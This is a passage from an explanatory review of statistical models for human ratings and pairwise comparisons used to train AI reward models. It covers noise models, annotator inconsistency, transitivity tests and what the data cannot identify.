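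Shah and co-authors also estimated the items' values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a smaller average squared error than numerical answers for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but a slightly larger one for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

### A rule for choosing, and what it needs

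Shah and colleagues wanted a rule that would hold for any number of items and answers. They used minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimation method when the true utilities are the hardest ones for it. With m items and n ratings spread evenly over them, the minimax squared error per item is t²m/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between

0.0008κ × σ²m/n and (5/κ²) × σ²m/n.

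σ is the noise in a whole comparison (s√2 in the notation above), and κ = Φ(2B/σ) × Φ(−2B/σ), where B is the furthest any utility can be from the average. The factor m/n appears in every expression and cancels, so the choice between ratings and comparisons depends only on the two noise levels and B. A method that suits a small study will therefore also suit a large one.

The theorem is a weak practical guide because its two bounds are far apart. Since κ is never more than a quarter, the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only if σ is less than about a ninth of t, and that ratings do better only if σ is more than about 70 times t. Every ratio of σ to t estimated from the experiments falls between these limits. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. The 0.80 rule gives a definite answer where the theorem gives none,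 but only when the items are nearly equal and there are many answers.

Both rules also require the analyst to know the noise levels in advance. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring them first, on a few questions with known answers. This works for factual questions, such as the distance between two cities, but for preferences there is usually no answer key. Asking the same person twice measures only how consistent they are, so it misses any mistake they make both times.

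### Trading large gains against small ones

Comparisons are best at measuring small gaps, but large gaps often matter more. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that comparisons are therefore the wrong data for training language models. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error, a gain of 100 units, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, a gain of 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall.

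Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't reveal how much each prompt matters. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

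The proof treats every comparison as an error-free report of which answer is better. Errors make the problem easier if the analyst knows the error model, because the analyst can then infer the size of the gap between two answers from how often people choose the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the analyst cannot observe how often this happens. They add that people would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, even though the medical choice matters far more.

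The objection about single comparisons is less serious than it looks, because a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. The spelling example is harder to answer. Even if the Thurstone model is correct, utility gaps of 10 and 100 noise units would both produce practically no errors, so no realistic dataset could distinguish them. If a spelling mistake is trivial but easy to spot, the noise in that comparison must be unusually small, and a model with one noise scale for all pairs can't represent this.

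Their solution is to ask people how much better the preferred answer is, in money. A labeller picks the better of two answers and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though nobody actually pays. Some questions instead ask for the size of an improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The researchers divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, to put everyone on a common scale. They then train a model so that the difference in utility it assigns to two answers matches the rescaled amount. The method assumes that utility is proportional to money, and the rescaling removes any real difference in how much labellers care.

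If stating an amount adds no noise of its own, the answer provides Fisher information of 1/(2s²), however far apart the items are. This is 1.6 times as much as a plain comparison provides when the items are nearly equal, and more than nine times as much when they are three noise units apart. Labellers said that giving an amount made each question take only 6–10% longer.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers and ran three experiments. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

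The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, training on amounts favoured the preferred one 92% of the time. This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information about strength of preference, although the researchers had piloted several set-ups and expanded one that looked promising.

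In the second experiment, an existing reward model simulated the human, and training on amounts gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO. But the simulated amounts were exact, so the result shows how well this training could work without noise.

The third used the amounts people stated to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On new pairs, this model agreed with the human choice about as often as the DPO model did (51.6% against 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by its stated amount, agreement was 56.7% against 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of wins against GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. These improvements are small, and both models' agreement with human choices was close to chance.

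### The case against asking for numbers

The weak point is the assumption that stating an amount adds no noise. AI developers turned to comparisons partly because they expected people to use numbers inconsistently. In a check on a small shared set of Whitfill and Slocum's questions, agreement between labellers was only about 67%.

Experts have this difficulty too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge legal work that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers scored each document against a detailed list of criteria, and for others they compared documents in pairs. The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while the scores did so 54.2% of the time, barely above chance. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a score. If the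 gaps in quality were the same in both conditions, these success rates would imply under Thurstone's model that the scores were about four times as noisy as the comparisons, far past the break-even point.

That estimate is probably too favorable to comparisons. The better documents tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge new pairs in which the weaker document was longer, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Thoroughness may require more words, or the lawyers may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality. The scoring criteria may also have missed the qualities that the researchers varied, since documents of different intended quality received the same points on about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks.

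*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result for a simpler task. People judging how well captions fitted images were faster and agreed more often when they compared than when they rated.

None of this is direct evidence against willingness to pay, because the lawyers scored each document on its own, while Whitfill and Slocum's labellers saw two answers and put a number on the difference between them. Those labellers still compared the answers directly, which seems to be what makes comparisons accurate, and they also recorded how large the difference was.

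### Choosing the next question

The accuracy of estimates from comparisons also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that for a fixed number of comparisons, the chain's total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items. If the comparisons are spread over all pairs, or every item is compared with one common reference item, the error grows only with the square of the number of items. In experiments with 140 workers per task, comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst.

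Those designs fix the questions in advance. An analyst who sees each answer before asking the next question can do better, because comparisons are most informative between near equals, and the analyst can use early answers to find them. Goldberger and Rudi work this out for picking the best few items from a large pool. At the start, a comparison may be wasted on the two worst items, while a few easy thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly separate promising items from poor ones. Later, the leading items all get a thumbs up, so only comparisons can separate them.

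Their method keeps a running estimate of every utility, with its uncertainty. If v is the current variance of the difference between two items, one comparison is expected to remove the share

δ = [β²v / (1 + β²v)] × φ(α)² / (Φ(α)Φ(−α))

of it. Here β is the reliability of comparisons, and α is the expected difference, scaled so that Φ(α) is the predicted chance that the first item wins. The last factor has the same form as in the Fisher information of a comparison. It peaks at 0.64 when the outcome is a toss-up, so one yes-or-no answer can't be expected to remove more than 64% of the variance. The same formula covers ratings, with the threshold in place of the second item.

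Rewarding any reduction in uncertainty, as Goldberger and Rudi mistakenly did at first, unfairly favours ratings. Suppose two items are unfamiliar and, as in their simulations, each utility has a variance of 10 and β is 0.316 for ratings and 0.439 for comparisons. Rating one item removes 3.2 units of variance, while comparing the two removes 2.5 from each, or 5.1 in total. If a comparison costs twice as much as a rating, the rating appears to be the better choice, because it removes 3.2 units of variance per unit of cost and the comparison removes 2.5.

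But the aim is to find the better item, so only the variance of the difference between the two utilities matters. The rating reduces this variance by 3.2 and the comparison by 10.1, or 5.1 per unit of cost, so the comparison is now the better choice. Half of the rating's apparent benefit came from learning about the average of the two utilities.

Goldberger and Rudi correct for this by measuring each item against an estimated cutoff between the best few and the rest. The cutoff moves with the utilities, so shifting them all by the same amount leaves each item's distance from it unchanged. The method scores each question by how much it reduces the expected size of selection mistakes, meaning how far a chosen item may fall below the cutoff or a rejected one rise above it. A question can score above zero even if no answer would change the current selection, because the answer may show what to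 ask next. Near the end of the budget, when few questions remain, the method switches to questions that could improve the selection immediately.

In a simulation with 40 items and two places, where each comparison used three times as much of the budget as a rating, the method used most of the first half of the budget on ratings. It spread them almost evenly at first, then concentrated them on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparisons, mostly between items near the cutoff.

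In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, the benefit of mixing ratings and comparisons depended on how much of the budget each comparison used. Ratings alone left a shortfall in the utility of the selected items that was 1.3 to 16 times as large as the full method's. Comparisons alone did about as well as a mixture when each used twice as much of the budget as a rating. When each used three times as much, the shortfall grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture. Spending half the budget on ratings and then the rest on comparisons did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

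The method needs the accuracy of both ratings and comparisons as inputs, and Goldberger and Rudi tested what happens when those inputs are wrong. Overestimating people's accuracy did no measurable harm, but underestimating it could increase the shortfall. When simulated people judged 85% of ratings and 90% of comparisons correctly, but the method was set to 75% and 85%, the shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than with the correct values. Good items collected thumbs up faster than the assumed accuracy implied, so the method began comparing them too early and had to return to rating the others later.

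## How people's judgements depart from the models

The error models described so far all assume that errors in separate answers are independent, that the difference in utility alone determines how often people pick the worse item, that a person's utilities stay the same from one occasion to the next, and that ratings and comparisons reflect the same utilities. People's answers sometimes contradict each of these assumptions, although random error explains much of the apparent contradiction.

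### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check on stability is to repeat a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used stored facts about the person. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 pairs, or 68%. The figure was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

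Random error alone could produce this result, just as it can make two people with identical utilities disagree. Someone with fixed utilities who errs independently one time in five would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If errors are random, people should also repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, though with so few pairs the 15-point difference could be chance. The 68% figure is a rough comparison because participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that faded rather than reversed.

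Repeating a question several times at different delays could separate random error from a change of mind, which a single repeat can't do. Random error causes as much disagreement after an hour as after a month, while drifting utilities cause more as time passes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. On several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no stable attitude to measure.

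Repeated answers can also agree so often that their errors may not be independent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a 3 Musketeers bar. For each of the two snacks the paper examines in detail, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. If errors were independent, people would have to give their usual answer about 99% of the time to agree with themselves this often. They may be that sure of their preferences, or they may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. If they are repeating them, the errors are not independent, and ten answers contain little more information than one.

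Si's own statistical test allows for people either deciding afresh on each occasion or always repeating their first choice. In a simulation with 200 people, it detected a given departure from the model 95% of the time in the first case and 84% of the time in the second. None of this directly tests whether a person's repeated choices are independent. Repeating the question probably can't test that on its own, because a strong preference and a good memory both produce identical answers.

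### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the judgements used to train language models always record preferences. They place answers on a spectrum by how much each one reveals about the person's values. Non-attitudes are at the bottom and come from people who have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Constructed preferences are higher up. People form them on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, so a different wording may produce a different answer. Genuine preferences are at the top and stay the same when the question is reworded or asked again later. They add measurement artefacts, such as a score from someone who has not read the model's answer properly.

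A random utility model already covers part of this spectrum. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that the model can measure, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences. Non-attitudes are harder to handle because they look exactly like ties in comparisons. The person picks each item half the time in both cases, but only a tie reveals something about the person's values.

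Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for placing answers on the spectrum. An analyst can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two items, or see whether a person takes the same position on several items that involve the same value. Answers that change on repetition suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of the checks detects a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

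Few datasets contain the repeated items that these checks need, but Ghafouri and colleagues found approximate repeats in two. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses during conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is unclear because the main analysis gives 20% of 683 pairs, while a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off gives 55% of about 44,000.

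The clearest cases are 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

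These proportions are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. They also classified the cases largely by their own view of whether anyone could care about the content. They found it implausible that people have preferences about greetings, so they counted every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But something earlier in the conversation might have made the same greeting seem better on one day than on another.

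One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms made the same request in different words, and that in four other pairs one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. For the three reworded pairs, 71% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. For the other four, people rated the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points 8% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an independent check of the researcher's judgements.

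### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

One study measures how inconsistently each person rates prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. It divides the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio of 1 means that someone's ratings of privacy prompts, for example, are as scattered as their ratings in general. Most people scored below 1. The scores formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and demographic, political and psychological variables barely predicted them.

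The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If both halves supplied about the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only six or seven points. The detailed results give the number, but not the percentage, of prompts whose majority label changed in simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the label changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half.

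This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters. The two halves judge harm differently, so an analyst who filters out the inconsistent half also chooses a stricter standard. It doesn't show that the remaining annotators are right, or even that they make fewer errors, because real differences between prompts lower the consistency score. If one person rates every privacy prompt at 95, and another rates the mild ones at 20 and the serious ones at 90, the first gets the better score, although the second may have read the prompts more carefully.

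Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a standard noise model is poorly equipped to explain why inconsistent annotators are more lenient. But noise alone can lower average ratings, because errors near the top of a bounded scale mostly push ratings down. Item A from the running example has a utility of 1, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. If bad, middling and good count as 1, 2 and 3, its average rating is 2.62 when the noise scale is 1 and 2.37 when it is 2. Similarly, if most people think that most of the prompts in a theme are harmful, the noisier annotators will give lower harm ratings on average without being any more lenient. The threshold model predicts this, but someone who averages raw scores would mistake it for a difference in values.

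Whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models is, as Ghafouri and colleagues say, an open question.

### Are some comparisons harder than others?

In the Bradley-Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's, only the difference in utility affects how often people choose the worse item. An analyst can test this without knowing the link function, by looking at three items at a time. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Stochastic transitivity is a condition on how often A must then beat C, and it comes in three strengths:

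- Weak: A beats C at least half the time.
- Moderate: A beats C more often than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.
- Strong: A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two.

If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the conditions hold or fail as follows:

| How often A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | holds | holds | holds |
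| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

If only the difference in utility matters, the strong condition must hold, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, which makes A against C the easiest choice of the three. When the strong condition fails for a single person, some pairs must be harder to compare than their utilities imply. In Si's example, a buyer finds it fairly easy to choose between two laptops that differ only in colour, but hard to choose between two with different operating systems, speeds and storage, even if one of them is much better for the buyer.

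A more general model divides the difference in utility by the difficulty of the comparison, c:

P(A beats B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / c(A, B)).

Here F is a link function. If c behaves like a distance, so that the difficulty of comparing A with C is never more than the difficulty of comparing A with B plus that of comparing B with C, the moderate condition holds. Thurstone's general law, which allows unequal and correlated errors, is a model of this kind. If c can take any positive value for each pair, only the weak condition is guaranteed.

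In a second part of the snack experiment, each of the 31 people chose once between every pair of the 17 snacks. When Si pooled the choices, 41.8% of the 680 sets of three snacks broke the strong condition, 10.7% broke the moderate one and 4.0% broke the weak one. For example, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time, when the strong condition requires at least 84%. An analyst might conclude that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit.

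Differences in taste explain the same figures without any errors. Suppose 58% of people rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third, and 3% rank KitKat first, Fruit Snacks second and M&M's third. Another 23% put Fruit Snacks first and KitKat second, and 16% put Fruit Snacks first and M&M's second. If everyone always chooses the snack they prefer, these rankings produce exactly the observed percentages. Answers to the repeated questions about the 3 Musketeers bar support this explanation. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always gave the reverse answers.

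Si's test checks whether the pooled choices could have come from some mixture of people who each satisfy the strong condition. For three items, the test comes down to an inequality. Anyone who prefers C to A must also prefer B to A or C to B, so the share of people choosing C over A can't exceed the sum of the shares choosing B over A and C over B. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time and A beat C only 60% of the time, differences in taste could not fully explain the choices, because the 40% share choosing C over A is more than 10% plus 10%.

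No set of three, four or five snacks failed this test. Si repeated it on 192,000 judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like the original. In the pooled data, 29.8% of 22,400 sets of three broke the strong condition, but only 0.1% were incompatible with a mixture of consistent people. With five items, about 5% of randomly generated choice probabilities would pass the test. More of them, 12%, would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, yet it fits the real data less well.

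So differences between people are enough to explain these violations, but that doesn't show that all comparisons are equally hard. The people in the snack experiment saw each pair only once, and the public image data do not identify who gave which answer, so we can't tell from either dataset whether any one person satisfies the strong condition. Testing this would require the same person to repeat each comparison many times, and they might remember their earlier answers.

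### Ratings against comparisons

Combining ratings with comparisons makes sense only if both express the same utilities. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from an early language model. Thirteen people rated the answers from 1 to 7, and 13 people, apparently a separate group, compared them in pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each answer or pair, then converted the ratings into comparisons. These did not match the direct comparisons in about 60% of cases.

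| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% |
| One gives a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
| Ratings and comparisons favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other favoured an answer. When both methods favoured an answer, they favoured different ones about a third of the time.

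Noise could account for nearly all of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the combined comparisons of the other three. A match scored one point and a tie on one side only scored half a point, and the average was 62.7%. Ratings and comparisons score 63.1% on the same measure, so people who rated agreed with people who compared about as well as people who compared agreed with one another. Two combined judgements should agree somewhat better than one person does with a combined judgement, so the methods may really differ somewhat, but by much less than the 60% figure suggests.

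The researchers then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with both kinds of feedback coming from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. But when people gave ratings, the model trained on ratings led by less than one point on 553 prompts, which could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer that the model trained on comparisons lost its advantage under ratings.

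A better test would have the same people both rate and compare the same items. Psychologists have known since Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 work that a person may choose A over B and still give B the higher number. Such evidence seems scarce for AI outputs. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, people's preferences closely followed the differences between their own ratings. But people who have just rated two answers are likely to choose the one they rated higher, so this may overstate how well separate judgements would agree.

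*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used a design that comes closer. Participants saw four answers to a request for advice, some by people and some by AI models, and rated them one at a time on six scales before ranking them. Comparing each person's ranking with their ratings would show how often the two conflict. To show that the conflict is more than noise, the researchers would also need participants to repeat some of the ratings and rankings, because someone who contradicts their own earlier ranking a third of the time will sometimes contradict their ratings too.

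Judges can easily appear to contradict themselves when two items are nearly tied. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models acting as judges gave competing answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. Forced to choose between the answers, they often picked a different one when asked again. A random utility model predicts such reversals for any judge who has to choose between two items of nearly equal utility.

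### Extra noise and errors with a direction

When inferring utilities, the errors that matter most are those that don't average out over many answers. Disagreement on a retest averages out, provided that the person's utilities have not changed. Non-attitudes in comparisons also favour neither item, so they shrink the estimated gaps in utility without changing the order. A hard comparison acts like a larger noise scale for that pair. The better item still wins more than half the time, but a model with one noise scale for every pair will underestimate the gap. Repeating remembered answers doesn't favour any particular item either, but it makes the analyst too confident, because one error can be counted ten times.

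Changing the wording of a request can cause errors that cancel out in the average or errors that many people share. In PluriHarms, two of the reworded pairs produced large disagreements at similar rates, but the gap between the average ratings was much larger for one pair. For a question about how to reverse-engineer an app to find security weaknesses, 22% of people rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, but the disagreements nearly cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, 24% of people rated the wordings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 for the version that mentioned ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the version that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Asking more people would not remove that 15-point difference. If the two requests are equivalent, many annotators made errors in the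 same direction, so their errors were not independent.

Random answers can also bias ratings, because they pull the averages of very good and very bad items towards the middle. Differences in how people interpret a criterion cause bias too. If most annotators take "helpful" to mean "informative", their ratings will favour informative answers, and collecting more ratings won't remove that bias.

Length may be another source of directional error. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), AI responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after controlling for the prompt, the model and the response's position. That was more than the 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt. Lists and headings added 1.9 points. The effect did not appear in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons, where preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, but those answers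 were all short. Favouring longer answers is also not necessarily an error. Some people want them, and others may use length as a shortcut, as the lawyers who compared legal documents may have done. Both groups would choose the longer answer every time, so repeating the question could not distinguish them.

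## What the answers leave undetermined

Two descriptions of a person can differ and still predict exactly the same ratings and comparisons, in which case no amount of data will show which description is right. For example, a person who rates long answers highly may want long answers or may be using length as a shortcut for judging quality.

### Identifiability

θ stands for everything unknown about a person, such as their utilities, noise scale and thresholds, and p(θ) is the full list of answer probabilities that θ implies. Unlimited data would reveal only p(θ), so θ is identifiable if different values of θ always give different p(θ). A single feature of θ, such as which of two items has the higher utility, is identifiable if it is the same for all values of θ that give the same p(θ). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts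 and colleagues, 2022) describes what remains undetermined by listing the changes that leave the data the same. Data determine utilities "up to" a set of changes if those changes, and no others, leave the answer probabilities the same.

Having too little data is a different problem. If A has beaten B in three of four comparisons, the gap in utility could easily be 0.3 or 2 noise units, and a few hundred more comparisons would show which is closer. Distinguishing a gap of 10 noise units from a gap of 100 is also a problem of too little data, because the two gaps imply different probabilities that A wins, even though no realistic dataset would be large enough to tell them apart.

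When θ is not identifiable, two values of θ have the same likelihood, so each new answer multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A prior can favour one of them, but the odds between them stay at their prior value however many answers arrive. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this point to argue against three popular remedies: a Bayesian prior, a larger neural network and more data of the same kind.

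### Three changes that comparisons cannot detect

With a known link function F and one reliability β for all pairs, the probability of a choice is

P(A beats B) = F(β(u(A) − u(B))).

The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility gap, so three changes leave them all the same. Adding the same number to all utilities does not change the gap. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and dividing β by it, which multiplies the noise scale by that number, does not change the product. Reversing the signs of both β and all the utilities does not change the product either.

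Here are the three changes applied to A, B and C, with the normal link and β = 1/(σ√2):

| Version | A | B | C | β | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 10 added | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Doubled, with twice the noise | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Reversed | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

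In the third row, the person cares twice as much about every difference and is twice as careless. In the last row, the person values C most but has misread the buttons. Almost everyone rules out the last row by assuming that β is positive, which is usually sensible, but the comparisons don't support that assumption.

This model leaves nothing else undetermined. If the comparisons link all the items, inverting F gives β times every gap, so the ratio of any two gaps is identifiable. If the analyst also knows β, the gaps themselves are identifiable and only the additive constant remains, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains for RLHF. Estimation software usually sets the zero and the unit by convention. For example, *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the utilities sum to zero, and Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidated Dataset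 and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, set the unit by the 75% rule from Pérez-Ortiz's earlier study.

The additive constant is no longer arbitrary if one option has a utility of zero by definition. Skalse and colleagues study people who compare stretches of an AI system's behaviour, where the utility of a stretch is the sum of the rewards for its steps. An empty stretch has a total of zero, so comparing other stretches with it reveals their absolute totals. For chatbot reward models, however, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the analyst can add a different constant for each prompt without changing any probability.

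The analyst can recover the ratios of gaps only because people make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons leave more undetermined than comparisons with logistic noise. They stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, which we have so far assumed the analyst knows.

### When the link function is unknown

Suppose that A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Let d₁ be the gap between A and B, and d₂ the gap between B and C. The logistic link turns a probability into a gap by taking the logarithm of the odds, which gives d₁ = 0.85 and d₂ = 1.39, a ratio d₁/d₂ of 0.61. The normal link gives 0.52 and 0.84, a ratio of 0.62. The ratios are nearly equal, and both links come close to fitting all three figures, with the logistic predicting that A beats C 90.3% of the time and the normal 91.4%.

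This agreement comes from the similar shapes of the two curves. If the analyst knows only that the link increases and passes through one half at zero, it has to satisfy

F(d₁) = 0.7, F(d₂) = 0.8 and F(d₁ + d₂) = 0.9.

An increasing curve can pass through these points whenever d₁ is smaller than d₂, because d₁ + d₂ is larger than either. Any ratio d₁/d₂ between 0 and 1 therefore fits the data perfectly. With d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 1, for example, the curve rises steeply to 0.7 at a gap of 0.1, slowly to 0.8 at a gap of 1, and steeply again to 0.9 at a gap of 1.1. The data determine the order of the items and which gap is smaller, but not the sizes of the gaps.

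A curve like that is hard to believe, and the mild assumption that small errors are more common than large ones excludes it. Under that assumption, the link rises more and more slowly as the gap grows. It rises 20 points over the first d₁, 10 points over the next d₂ − d₁, and another 10 over the next d₁. For the slope never to increase, d₂ − d₁ must lie between d₁/2 and d₁, so d₁/d₂ must lie between 1/2 and 2/3. The three probabilities and this assumption therefore give a range close to the answer from the logistic and normal curves.

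Comparing more items also helps. If A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C under every increasing link, so a large set of closely spaced items can serve as a ruler for the other gaps. Even then, the answers don't determine the scale's zero or unit.

### When the errors differ from pair to pair

So far we have assumed that every pair has the same link function and that the better item wins more than half the time. Without that assumption, the answers may not even determine which item has the higher utility. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) show in *Time Will Tell* that an item can win most comparisons and still have the lower utility if the noise is asymmetric. Suppose that A seems better than B by 1 unit on 76% of occasions, and B seems better by 5 units on the other 24%. A wins 76% of the comparisons, but its average advantage is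 0.76 × 1 − 0.24 × 5 = −0.44, so B has the higher utility.

The example works only if utility means the average of what the person perceives and the two items have errors of different shapes. If both errors are independent draws from one distribution, the error in the difference is symmetric, and the item that wins more often is the better one. An analyst who doubts the symmetry can sometimes work out which item is better by also recording how long each choice takes.

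Assuming normal noise is enough to recover the order of the items, because the noise is symmetric, but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Thurstone's general law allows unequal and correlated errors, so the error in the difference has its own standard deviation for each pair. A win rate determines only the gap divided by that standard deviation. Three items give three win rates but leave four unknowns, because there are two gaps and three standard deviations, minus one for the arbitrary choice of unit.

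Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of utilities and correlations give the same win rates. In the 70-80-90 example, the only restriction on the three standard deviations is that none can exceed the sum of the other two. This allows d₁/d₂ to be anything from about 0.15 to 1.75, so the analyst can't tell which gap is larger, even with normal noise and exact win rates.

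Asking people to pick the best of three items solves this problem. Suppose A, B and C have equal utility, so that every comparison of two is a toss-up. If their errors are independent and equally large, people pick each item a third of the time. If A and B are near copies, whatever makes one look good also makes the other look good, and people pick C about half the time. Comparisons of two items can't distinguish these cases because they are toss-ups in both. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, under normal noise, choices among three identify all the utilities and correlations, apart from the zero and unit of the utility scale.

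*Attention Limited Reward Learning* relaxes the model furthest. Each pair has its own level of attention, which multiplies the gap in utility, and its own default, a pull towards one item regardless of utility. The log-odds of choosing A over B are attention times the gap, plus the default. If A wins 76% of the time, the log-odds are 1.15. The person may value A one unit more than B, with attention 1.15 and no default, or may value B one unit more than A, with attention 0.5 and a default of 1.65 towards A. The paper proves that without some limit on the defaults, any utilities can fit any set of win rates, so comparisons provide no information about utility.

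### What two known thresholds settle

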